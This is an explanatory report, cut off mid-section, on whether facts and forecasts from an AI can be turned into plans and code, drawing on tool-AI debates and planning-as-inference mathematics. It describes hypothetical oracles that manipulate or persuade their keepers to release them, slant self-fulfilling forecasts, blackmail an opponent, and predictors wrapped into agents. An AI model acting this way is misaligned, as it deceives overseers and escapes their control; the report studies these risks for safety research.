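# Why facts, forecasts, plans and code from an AI can be turned into one another

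## Facts, forecasts, plans and code as kinds of AI answer

People find it hard to supervise an artificial intelligence (AI) that knows more than they do. Some safety proposals address this by limiting the form of the AI's answers. Users would accept facts and forecasts but refuse plans and computer programs, because carrying out a plan or running a program may have effects they did not foresee. Critics object that the permitted answers can be converted into the forbidden ones. A forecast of what a successful person would do can serve as a plan, and enough yes-or-no facts can spell out a program. The restriction's value depends on whether such conversions work and how much effort they take.

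In her book *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists hold the same items, but they differ in what has to change when a list does not match the basket. *Against representations with two directions of fit*, a philosophical paper that discusses the example, quotes Anscombe's answer that in the shopper's case "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", while in the detective's case the mistake is in the record. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he cannot fix the mistake by changing the list, whereas a detective who wrote "butter" for that purchase should correct his record. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, a phrase Anscombe did not use.

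The example separates the content of a text from its use. If the detective hands his record to a second shopper the next morning, it becomes a shopping list, unchanged. It may be a poor one, because it says only "cheese" where the first shopper knew which cheese he wanted, so the second has to work out which cheese to buy. *Against representations with two directions of fit* argues that no single representation can have both directions of fit towards the same content. Suppose that a list says "bananas" and the basket holds none. If each had to be changed to match the other, the shopper would put bananas in, the writer would cross them off the list, and the two would disagree again, without end. If the paper is right, a text that works as both a record and an instruction does so in two separate uses, and a rule about what an AI may write governs only the first.

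### The four answer types

An answer type is the form that an AI's answer takes. The examples in the table all concern a traveller with a morning flight.

| Answer type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A statement offered as true of the world or of mathematics, now or in the past | The 7.40 train reached the airport on time on 28 of the last 30 weekdays. |
| Forecast | A probability, or a sampled description, of what will happen or would happen under a stated condition | A traveller who takes the 7.40 has a 93 per cent chance of catching the flight. |
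| Plan | A sequence of actions offered as a way to reach a goal | Leave home at 7.15, take the 7.40 and go straight to security. |
| Code | The text of a program for a computer to run | A script that reads the timetable each night and sets the traveller's alarm. |

These definitions use the words "offered as" because a fact in this sense can turn out false and a plan can fail. A sampled description is one possible course of events, drawn with the probability that the forecaster gives it. An example is a made-up page from tomorrow's diary. Conversion means using answers of one type to get the content of another type.

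The wording of an answer does not always show which type it is. "I am going to take the 7.40 train" may be a forecast or a decision. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Anscombe's book, such a sentence expresses an intention, rather than just a prediction, if the question "Why?" applies to it. The traveller can answer with a reason for going, whereas an onlooker who says "She is going to take the 7.40 train" can offer only evidence that she will.

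A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as "Take the train on weekdays and drive at weekends". A plan such as the traveller's fixes one sequence of steps, whereas a policy also covers the mornings when something goes differently. A program can apply a policy without anyone reading the result.

### Oracles, tools, agents and predictors

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a narrow oracle that already outperforms any human at arithmetic. The definition doesn't restrict which questions people may ask, so without further rules they can ask an oracle for a plan.

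In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky proposed tool AI, which works out and displays options but leaves the action to people. His example was Google Maps. LessWrong's *Tool AI* explains that it plots a route and shows it to the user without driving the user there. The route is a plan, so a rule that admits only facts and forecasts is stricter than Karnofsky's proposal, and an objection to tool AI does not necessarily apply to the stricter rule.

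An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about an outcome. For example, a taxi driver who has to get a passenger to the airport by nine acts as an agent when he changes route because a road is closed. Writers on AI define agency differently. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the research organisation LawZero, treats agency as a matter of degree with three ingredients: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. A weighing scale has very limited affordances because it can only display weights, while a chess engine has goal-directedness because it prefers winning to losing. On this account, taking away any one ingredient removes much of the risk. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which an oracle becomes agentic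 if it either pursues a goal by itself, breaking it into smaller questions and deciding when to stop, or has access to an environment that it can inspect or change.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any oracle, or question-answering system, as an agent if it interacts with a persistent world, though its only actions are pieces of text and it has less control than other agents. This report instead calls an oracle an agent if it chooses its answers for their effects, which some systems called oracles may do and others may not.

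A predictive model is a system trained to estimate how likely some observations are, given others. A phone keyboard uses a small one to suggest the next word. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as predictive models too. In the paper's analogy, the text of the internet is like the output of a camera pointed at the world, and the model learns to predict what the camera will show next.

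Conditioning means asking such a model what is likely given a stated observation. A person does the same when they see wet umbrellas in a hallway and conclude that it is raining. The inference can also run backwards in time. Hubinger and colleagues point out that learning someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly implies that the treasure was already there yesterday. An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable by acting on it. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. When a user asks what will follow "if" something happens, the answer can depend on whether they mean observing it or making it happen.

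Hubinger and colleagues also separate observations from the facts behind them. In an example they take from earlier work, a camera watches a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts only the camera's picture gives the same forecast whether the diamond stays in place or a thief takes it and sets up a screen in front of the lens. Users who believe they have asked for a fact, such as whether the diamond is still there, can thus get an accurate forecast of what they will see instead.

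*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) includes a definition under which an agent needs a language model, a prompt that describes the situation and the behaviour wanted, and an action space, which is the set of tools it can use to act. These parts are often connected by a scaffold, ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its answers, much as a heating controller fetches the weather forecast every hour and turns the boiler up or down. A guardrail is a check that estimates the harm of an answer or action and can block it.

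### The hope for safety

One advantage of facts and forecasts over plans and programs is that people can compare a fact with other sources and a forecast with the event. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a way to do this on a large scale: the operators pick answers at random after the oracle has given them, and test those thoroughly. If the questions are ones that people could solve with enough time, a thousand tested answers would give a good estimate of how far to trust the rest, however many there are. The method is less useful for questions beyond human ability, which are the ones that make an advanced oracle attractive. People also cannot check a conditional forecast against events if its condition is never met.

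Such answers also leave the choice to people. A government that learns that a tax would probably lower carbon emissions still has to decide whether it wants the tax, and it can weigh matters nobody asked the AI about. When an AI gives a finished plan, it has already settled many of these questions, often without listing them.

The most ambitious part of the hope is that an AI confined to description might not need goals of its own. Fornasiere and colleagues compare it to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall without any preference about whom it hits. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that a system can honestly predict what agents will do, including how they will deceive, without being an agent that chooses its predictions for the effects those predictions would have. Developers may also find it easier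 to specify what they want from such a system. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* observes that libertarians and communists would give autonomous AIs very different values but would agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. Hubinger and colleagues add that prediction is a simple objective, which they expect a model to adopt more faithfully than other training goals.

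### Three strengths of the objection

The objection that answer types convert into one another can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

Claim 1 is that the content of a plan can be present in a forecast or a set of facts. Someone who asks how travellers who catch the morning flight usually get there will hear that they leave home at about 7.15 and take the 7.40. Nobody has offered a plan, yet the steps are all there. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a less innocent example, the question of what an expert chemist would "factually" do in the user's position to make LSD. Claim 1 says only that such cases exist, so a worked example or a mathematical construction can establish it. (The mathematics chiefly concerns conditioning a forecast on success and reading off the actions that came before.)

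Claim 2 is that a person can extract this content with little effort. It does not follow from claim 1. A complete national railway timetable determines the quickest way to visit every station in the country, but finding that route still takes a very large calculation. Evidence for claim 2 must show how many questions a user has to ask, how much they need to know to ask the right ones, how many errors the answers contain, and how much work it takes to put the pieces together. It must also compare this effort with the user's alternatives, because the conversion may help a great deal, even if it takes ten thousand questions, when the only alternative is ten years of study, but it helps little when the same plan is in a library.

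Claim 3 is that a program can extract the content automatically and act on it. If it holds, a system built only to forecast can become the main part of an agent, with no person reading its answers. In the simplest version, a scaffold asks the model what each available action would lead to, then carries out the one with the best forecast. Hubinger and colleagues call this direct planning, and warn that a program which always picked the action predicted to produce the most happy humans could bring about a world in which people merely look happy on camera. Bengio and colleagues concede that their safety guarantees concern the predictor and do not rule out its use inside an agentic system. It is still unclear how well such systems perform, since a conversion that works when an expert discards the absurd results may fail when a program acts on all of them. Experiments can test whether a predictor's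 forecasts stay accurate when a program searches among them for the best action, and deployed products can show what developers have built around models that only predict text.

### Two dangers that a restriction might address

One danger is that a person can misuse a true answer even when the AI works exactly as its makers intended. *Superintelligence 15* lists this risk for oracles, and Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists it even for an oracle or tool that its makers have successfully confined. Restricting the types of answer an AI may give guards against misuse by making harmful content harder to get. The harder it is to convert a permitted type of answer into a forbidden one, the better the restriction works. Bengio and colleagues leave misuse outside their safety argument. Fornasiere and colleagues would address it by controlling who may question the system and what they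 may ask.

The other danger is that the AI's own aims shape its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a crude case, in which an oracle persuades its keepers to release it. A less obvious danger can arise even if the AI has no wish to escape. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI that maximised the long-run accuracy of its predictions could gain by making the world more predictable. Some forecasts also help cause what they predict. For example, a published warning that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. If a warning and a reassurance would each come true once published, both would be accurate, so an AI that preferred one outcome could help bring it about by choosing which forecast to give, without lying.

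Evidence about one of these dangers may be of little use in assessing the other. If a program can easily turn an honest predictor into a planner, that bears on misuse and on claim 3, but it does not show whether a predictor with its own aims would slant its forecasts. A single restriction can also affect the two dangers differently. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an oracle that is allowed to answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Such short answers would make it much harder for the oracle to persuade its keepers, and a user would need to ask a great many questions to get a long program out of it. The paper warns, however, that the oracle could still push human development in a chosen direction through the content of its answers.

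## The argument from thought experiments about tools and oracles

People argued about tools and oracles long before anyone could build a capable one, so they relied on imagined cases. In a 2012 essay, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on making advanced AI safe, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces this part of the essay, presents the difference as two short programs. Both first use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then describes that action to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out.

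Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in most software and leave the execution out, and that the remaining program would have no reason to trick anyone. He also answered the worry that a tool would have to act to collect data, saying it could work from the data it had and print a recommendation to collect more.

Karnofsky's definition also shows how to turn a tool into an agent. He relied on the separation between the two for safety, but if the programs differ only in their last instruction, anyone who can edit the code can easily change "display" to "execute". The tool might still be safe as long as nobody edits it, but his critics disputed that too.

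### Searching for an action and reporting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He quoted Karnofsky's sketch of a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by the user's wishes and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that no program can try every action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and faster route-finding methods return a route that is only close to the best. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. In 2012 they still could not compute the shortest solution for each position.

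The plan a tool shows therefore depends on its search method as well as on the user's wishes. Two tools with the same instructions and equally good predictions may show different plans because each search method produces some plans more readily than others. A driver might lose a few minutes as a result, but two plans to cut a country's carbon emissions could differ in ways the user never thought to mention. This is a problem with tools, but it doesn't make them agents. A route-finder that stops early has still searched only among roads, without taking the driver's reactions into account.

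Reporting the result raises a harder problem. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Users will want an explanation they can understand, so the programmer needs a rule for choosing among explanations. Yudkowsky argued that the obvious rules go wrong:

- A rule that rewards only accurate expectations would allow an example from one of the forum's readers. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the oracle tells him that he will certainly die soon. He ends his life, so the disease is gone at no cost and the forecast has come true.
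- A rule that rewards good outcomes could favour a false explanation, if believing it would lead the user to do the right thing.
- A rule that rewards the user's happiness could favour persuading the user to take drugs.

Each of these rules scores what happens after someone reads the text. A comment under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in Karnofsky's sketch. When the program predicts the outcome of an action, it may be predicting what would happen if people carried out the action, or what would happen if the program displayed it. These are different interventions, do(people follow the plan) and do(the screen shows the plan).

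Suppose a driver can cross a river by bridge or by tunnel. The bridge is quicker, but he is nervous, and if he sees it recommended he will panic and take a long detour. A program that scores routes as if the driver followed them will show the bridge, while one that scores the effect of showing each route will show the tunnel. The second program may serve this driver better, but exaggerating the traffic on the bridge would raise its score in the same way. Because it chooses its answer for the effect on him, it is an agent, even though it only displays text.

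Tools and agents can therefore still be distinguished after Yudkowsky's reply, but the difference is in how they score a plan, so checking whether a program sends emails or moves money won't tell them apart. LawZero's Scientist AI proposal depends on staying on the safe side of a similar distinction. Google Maps can do this because every user understands a blue line on a map. Its designers can therefore fix the form of the report in advance, but a plan to cure a disease has no such standard form.

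### How much depends on the summary

Stuart Armstrong took up that difficulty in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagined an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a tool would list both and let people pick the second. Armstrong thought a real list would be far longer, with many variations on killing people and perhaps no good plan. He granted that such a list would still be useful, because people could correct the AI's instructions and ask again.

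The entries on a real list would also be much harder to recognise. A plan would consist of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, and the user would depend on the AI's summary to learn that they ended in mass death. Armstrong concluded that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem". If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree will score highly. People can't train the AI by picking the best summaries from a list either, because they don't know what the summaries describe. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but Armstrong thought neither would give much assurance about plans that affect the whole future.

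This argument is strong for plans whose steps the reader cannot follow, but much weaker for a recipe or a train journey, where the reader can see what the steps lead to. One reader suspected that Karnofsky was imagining a more transparent and less powerful tool than the superintelligence Armstrong assumed.

Armstrong's point also counts against a rule that allows forecasts but not plans. A conditional forecast summarises what a course of action would lead to. If an oracle predicts that 98 per cent of patients will report feeling well after a treatment programme, the user has the summary without the steps of the programme, and so can't examine them to find out why so many patients would report feeling well.

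Armstrong did find one difference in the tool's favour. An agent could start on a plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. People following the same plan would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so a tool that took their reactions into account would not propose it. Armstrong concluded that the plans at the top of the tool's list would be ones that people couldn't stop, or wouldn't want to stop until it was too late. But this depends on how the tool scores plans. If it assumes that people will complete every step, a plan to kill people one by one might still come first, but making the plan attractive would not raise its score. Armstrong judged the tool "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much", and his reasons apply chiefly to tools that take people's reactions into account when scoring plans.

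### What supposedly safe questions ask for

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked forum readers in 2012 to suggest safe questions for an oracle. Several questions suggested in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* look like requests for information but are requests for plans or code.

One participant proposed asking an oracle what the top risks to the human race are in the near future and what people should do to reduce them. Answering the first half takes a forecast, and answering the second takes a plan. If the oracle may give only forecasts, the user could list a dozen measures, ask how much each would lower the risk and choose the best. This turns forecasts into a plan, but the user has to think of the measures, whereas an oracle that answered the original question would look for them itself. Thinking of them is hardest when people have no good ideas of their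 own, which is also when they would most want an oracle. The user could avoid this work by asking for a likely history of a world in which the risk had fallen, because the oracle would then have to supply the measures.

The same participant suggested asking how to start a business that makes a lot of money quickly without revealing that its owners have an oracle. This question asks for a plan. Answering it also requires the oracle to work out what would make people suspicious, so even an honest answer would be a guide to deceiving them.

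The thread also included the question "How do we write a friendly AI?", on the condition that the asker could trust the answer. The answer would be code, or a plan for writing it. Another participant advised asking for a proof too, both in English and in a form that a computer can check. A proof establishes a fact, and people can rely on the check even if they distrust the oracle that wrote the proof. They still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant by "friendly".

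Some of the dangers raised in the thread concern what an oracle does before it answers, so a rule about the form of the answer wouldn't help. One participant wondered whether an oracle asked what one plus one is might use every resource it could get to search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. Another replied that nobody would have a reason to build such a machine. When someone suggested limiting the oracle to 100 kilowatt-hours per question, the reply was that this could be enough energy to create a new entity, which would then do the rest of the work. One participant listed the question as one of six things that determine safety, along with the oracle's design, goals, background knowledge and containment, and what people do with the answers.

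### Describing a plan and finding one

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, returned to the subject in online conversations moderated by Nate Soares. Ngo distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world. He expected that systems trained mainly to predict would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world. He also compared solving problems and achieving outcomes to driving red cars and driving blue cars, and said that a training process that produces the first ability will produce something very close to the second, whether or not anyone wants it. He later asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument, because he had fitted them to Ngo's doubts.

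He was more hopeful about formal mathematics. He thought a program might prove a theorem slightly too hard for people by using memorised patterns and a lot of search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Planning in the real world seemed much more dangerous to him.

Ngo asked about a system that makes far better plans than any human but only writes them down. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a superintelligence that designs nanomachines. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a system that sends its DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and one whose operators read the sequences and retype them into an email. The example is convincing because the operators don't understand what they are typing, so they only delay the process. Like Armstrong's argument, it applies most strongly to plans that people can't evaluate, and less to something like a proposal for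 a new tax, which officials can read and judge.

Ngo then described a planner that takes a goal and a situation, real or hypothetical, and writes a plan for that situation. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system was coherent and might be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He thought danger remained partly because training might fail to produce a planner whose goals concerned only hypothetical situations, and partly because a plan that would harm the operators in the imagined situation might also harm the real operators who read it. He also pointed out that someone could describe the actual world to the planner as its hypothetical situation.

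Soares observed that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. Adding that line is the same edit that turns Karnofsky's tool into his agent. A thought experiment supports this part of Yudkowsky's case best, because a planner that accepts any situation as input also accepts the real one. A thought experiment can't confirm or refute his expectation about what training produces, which is a prediction about machine learning.

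Ngo also asked whether developers could get a system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1 per cent would be lethal in a system designing nanomachines, and that to be safe the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought about killing its operators. Ngo suspected that they disagreed partly because they were picturing systems of different strength.

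Yudkowsky's comic example of a safe planner was a one-line program that prints an instruction for Richard to go and save the world. The program is both safe and useless because finding that plan took no work. He thought the danger grew with the difficulty of finding the plan.

Raymond Arnold developed this thought in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a fictionalised account of a conversation with John Wentworth, another researcher. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. He thinks most of the promising plans involve acquiring resources and power, which help with almost any hard task. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans respect them all. Nobody in the example has acted or even chosen a plan. A careful user could reject the harmful plans,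 but would have to read a great many before finding a good one.

Wentworth is describing all possible plans, but no actual oracle would be equally likely to choose each one. Most possible routes from Paris to Rome pass through several unnecessary countries, yet a travel agent doesn't suggest them. A system that learned from human writing would presumably start with the sort of plans people write. His argument is stronger where those plans fail. If no plan that resembles a human one will cure cancer, a successful system has to find one that is less like ours, though the example doesn't show how different it must be.

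The rarity of good plans also matters less if people can recognise progress towards one. Suppose that one plan in a million is good and that judging a plan takes an hour. Judging plans at random would take more than a century of nonstop work. If people could instead tell which half of the remaining plans was more promising, 20 choices would reduce a million plans to one. They can do something like this with a soup, because a nearly right recipe tastes nearly right. But this method could mislead them if a persuasive summary made a plan with one fatal flaw look better than a safe but mediocre plan.

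### Where the argument starts to hold

In a comment on Arnold's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks. He thought the argument clearly failed for beating a chess grandmaster and guessed it failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Founding a billion-dollar company and curing cancer lie somewhere in between. Since the argument has the same structure in every case, Ngo said, its supporters need to explain what makes curing cancer different from chess.

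A commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while building a company is hard and entangled with the world. Ngo found this sensible, but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half of it or ten times as much. Another commenter thought that a specialised program might build a billion-dollar company by trading shares, but that building one that sells a real product against strong competitors would require a dangerous program. They reasoned that a system that can work out how to outwit competitors is close to working out how to outwit people in general. Neither commenter claimed to know the exact threshold.

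Even the chess example was disputed. One reader imagined an oracle that had to find the most reliable way to beat a grandmaster. It might tell the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, because he would take this as a threat to reveal an affair and let the player win. Ngo agreed that a more agentic system would do better, but said that a less agentic one could still play very well. Ordinary chess programs support his claim, because they search over moves on a board and have no information about an opponent's private life. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he also pointed out that AI had solved several of its "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected. According to an index published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), he expected narrow systems to do the same in many types of scientific research.

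The reader with the Madrid example also noticed that a complete plan for a chess game would be too long to write down, since it would need a reply to every possible move by the opponent. The oracle would have to give one move and tell the player to come back for the next. A player who could only get forecasts would do equally well by asking, at each turn, which move gives the best chance of winning. After perhaps 40 questions, a beginner would have played at the oracle's strength, following a policy that nobody had written out. This conversion takes very little effort and is harmless, so showing that an answer type converts easily does not show that the conversion is dangerous.

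### A barrier of unknown height

Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, accepted that tools can become agents but still defended oracles. He was answering Gwern's argument that tools lose to agents in competition, and he assumed that developers had already learned to build honest oracles that don't manipulate people. He argued that a company could lose control of a carefully restrained agent if a rogue employee deleted the restraints, whereas turning an oracle into an agent would be technically harder. He also thought that auditors could more easily enforce a rule against doing anything "except output pixels onto a screen" than a limit on an agent's influence.

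He called the barrier "probably not that high" and said that its height, and even its existence, would depend on how developers built the oracle and controlled access to it. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post has some errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking.

His rule lets an oracle display plans and code, so it doesn't make misuse harder for a person who can read the screen. The rule is aimed at programs that act on an oracle's answers, but an employee who copied every answer into a computer terminal without reading it would also turn the oracle into an agent, even though the oracle had only displayed pixels. A commenter similarly objected that people who remain technically in the loop may make little difference in practice.

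Yudkowsky's one line of code and Byrnes's barrier are guesses about how much work it takes to turn a question-answering system into one that acts. Karnofsky's pair of programs shows that the two kinds of system can share nearly all their contents, and the chess player's 40 questions show that forecasts can contain everything a player needs from a plan. Neither example shows how often the same approach would work for running a company or developing a cancer drug, how many questions an ordinary user would have to ask, or whether the extra line of code would produce a competent agent or one that soon fails.

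## The mathematics of getting a plan from a forecast

In the chess example, a beginner needed about 40 forecasts to play as well as an oracle. Probability theory lets us count the forecasts needed for other tasks, and also shows when the resulting plan will be bad. There are two main ways to get a plan from forecasts. One is to score actions, by asking what each action would lead to and taking the best. The other is to condition on success, by asking what people who reached the goal did and copying them. Neither method requires asking for a plan, but the two may produce different plans.

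### Scoring each action

Suppose that travellers to an airport take the motorway, the train or the back roads with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that those who take each route arrive on time with probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. Assume for now that only the route matters, so anyone who switches to the train has a 0.8 chance of arriving on time. A user who wants to be on time asks for P(on time | do(a)), the probability of arriving on time if they take route a, for each of the three routes. They then pick the route with the highest probability, which gives the plan "take the train". The number of other people who take the train doesn't affect this probability.

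*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes this method in general form. The designer specifies a world model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and the quantity that counts as utility. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility in that model.

Scoring takes a lot of computation when a plan has many steps. Five possible actions at each of ten steps make nearly ten million sequences to compare. Working backwards is much quicker. Once the user knows the chance of success from every state at the last step, they can use it to score the actions at the step before, and so on back to the start. If the world has 20 states, this takes 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 scores. The result is a policy, because it gives the best action in every state.

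There can also be too many states to calculate the best policy exactly. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds made up of several components, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Thirty on-off switches, for example, have more than a billion joint settings. Perfect forecasts of how each switch behaves would determine the best policy, but a user could only approximate it. The forecasts can therefore contain the plan's content (claim 1) without a person being able to extract it easily (claim 2).

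### Asking what successful people did

Scoring also requires the user to think of the actions. Conditioning on success avoids this, because the predictor supplies them. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(a | success) = P(a) × P(success | a) / P(success)

Here P(a), the action prior, is the share of people who take action a anyway. Out of 1,000 travellers, 180 arrive on time by motorway, 240 by train and 60 by back roads, 480 in all. So half of the punctual travellers took the train, although only 30 per cent of all travellers did. The last column of the table covers people who took the same route three times and were always on time, assuming the trips are independent.

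| Route | Share of all travellers | Chance of arriving on time | Share of those on time once | Share of those on time three times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.08 |
| Train | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Back roads | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

A user who copies a randomly chosen punctual traveller has a 59 per cent chance of arriving on time, compared with 48 per cent for travellers in general. Copying someone who was on time three times in a row raises this to 74 per cent. The chance approaches the train's 80 per cent as the run of successes gets longer.

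The rarer a condition is, the more strongly it selects. The strength of the selection, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the condition's probability. A one-bit condition is as likely as a coin landing heads, and a ten-bit condition is as likely as ten heads in a row. Being on time once has a probability of 0.48, or about 1.1 bits, and being on time three times in a row has a probability of 0.19, or about 2.4 bits.

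By Bayes' rule, a condition of b bits can multiply an action's share by at most 2^b. Suppose one traveller in a thousand comes by helicopter and is on time 99 per cent of the time. Someone who scores the routes will pick the helicopter immediately if they think to ask about it. But only about 0.2 per cent of the travellers who were on time once came by helicopter. The user would have to ask about people who were on time 27 times in a row, a condition of about 9.4 bits, before the helicopter became more common than the train. Conditioning therefore stays close to what people already do unless the condition is very selective. This keeps the plans familiar but limits how much they can improve on ordinary ones.

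If the user can only sample travellers from the predictor and discard the late ones, a condition of b bits takes about 2^b draws for each success. That is about two draws for one punctual trip, five for three in a row, and a billion for a condition of 30 bits. A predictor that accepts the condition directly avoids these repeated draws, but it must then be accurate about people who hardly ever appear in its training data.

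Researchers call the general method planning as inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) credits its introduction to Attias in 2003, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) says that Sergey Levine's tutorial states the approach most clearly. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, considers tasks with many steps, each of which brings a numerical reward. He adds an imaginary yes-or-no observation to every step, which reports whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is e^r, where r is the step's reward. (This is a valid probability only if rewards are never positive, but subtracting a constant from all of them takes care of that.)

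The user then conditions on a yes at every step. Each possible history gets a weight equal to its ordinary probability times e raised to its total reward. If nothing in the world is random and all actions are equally common beforehand, the most probable history is the one with the highest total reward, so finding it gives the best plan. If some actions are more common than others, Levine notes that their popularity works like an extra reward. In the airport example, a user who copies punctual travellers also copies some of their fondness for the motorway.

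Researchers have trained systems that plan in both of these ways. The mathematics shows two cases in which conditioning on success produces bad plans even if every forecast is correct.

### When success was luck

An investor can save, which pays 20 pounds for certain, or take a gamble that pays 100 pounds with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 50. The gamble's mean result is a loss of 35 pounds. If the investor asks what people who gained 100 pounds did, the answer is that they all gambled, since saving never pays that much. This forecast is true even if only one investor in a million gambles. An investor who compared the mean results would save.

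A less ambitious condition works better here. Suppose that half of 1,000 investors save and half gamble. All 500 savers make money, and so do 50 of the gamblers, so 91 per cent of those who make money are savers. But users who want an unusually good plan have to ask about unusually good results, which are often the ones that took the most luck.

Levine's method has the same problem in a less obvious form, because it averages e^r where an ordinary planner would average r. With rewards in pounds, the gamble's average includes 0.1 × e^100, which is far more than the e^20 for saving, so the gamble gets almost all the weight even though saving is the better option. If the investor measures the same money in hundreds of pounds, the gamble's average is about 0.82 and saving's is 1.22, so saving gets more weight, but only about 60 per cent.

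Levine traces this to conditioning, which changes the probabilities of the outcomes along with those of the actions, as if the investor had some control over the dice. Among people who gained 100 pounds, the gamble paid off every time, although it pays off only one time in ten for people who take it. He solves this by holding the outcome probabilities at their true values and letting only the action probabilities change. The method then maximises the average reward, plus a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied.

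With this repair, the conversion takes more work. To hold the outcome probabilities fixed, the user needs to know them for each action, and these are the same forecasts that scoring uses. Conditioning was attractive because the user could ask a single question about successful people and get the actions in the answer.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found that researchers use "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. Some look for the single most probable history, which may depend on good luck. Others look for the fixed list of actions that does best on average over what might happen. Unlike a policy, such a list can't adapt to events such as a cancelled train. Their paper proves that finding the best policy is a different type of inference from the usual ones, and argues that the usual ones are adequate substitutes only where chance plays a small part. Its tests on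 artificial problems and on tasks from the International Planning Competition support this. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) also moves away from single histories by inferring which whole policies are good, and it doesn't use the imaginary observations.

### When the choice is also a clue

The airport example assumed that only the route affected punctuality. But people who take the train may also leave home early. The prediction that 80 per cent of train passengers arrive on time would still be correct, but a late riser who switched to the train might not have an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time.

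This can reverse the advice. Suppose half the patients with some disease have a severe case. Doctors treat 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones. The treatment helps both groups, as the first two rows of the table show.

| Chance of recovery | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 50% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 95% | 90% |
| All patients, as doctors now treat them | 54.5% | 84% |
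| All patients, if everyone got the same care | 72.5% | 60% |

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, doctors treat 900 severe cases, of whom 450 recover, and 100 mild cases, of whom 95 recover. In total, 545 of the 1,000 treated patients recover. Of the 1,000 untreated patients, 900 have mild cases, and 840 recover in all. A predictor trained on these records will correctly forecast that an untreated patient is more likely to recover than a treated one. Severity confounds the comparison, because it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

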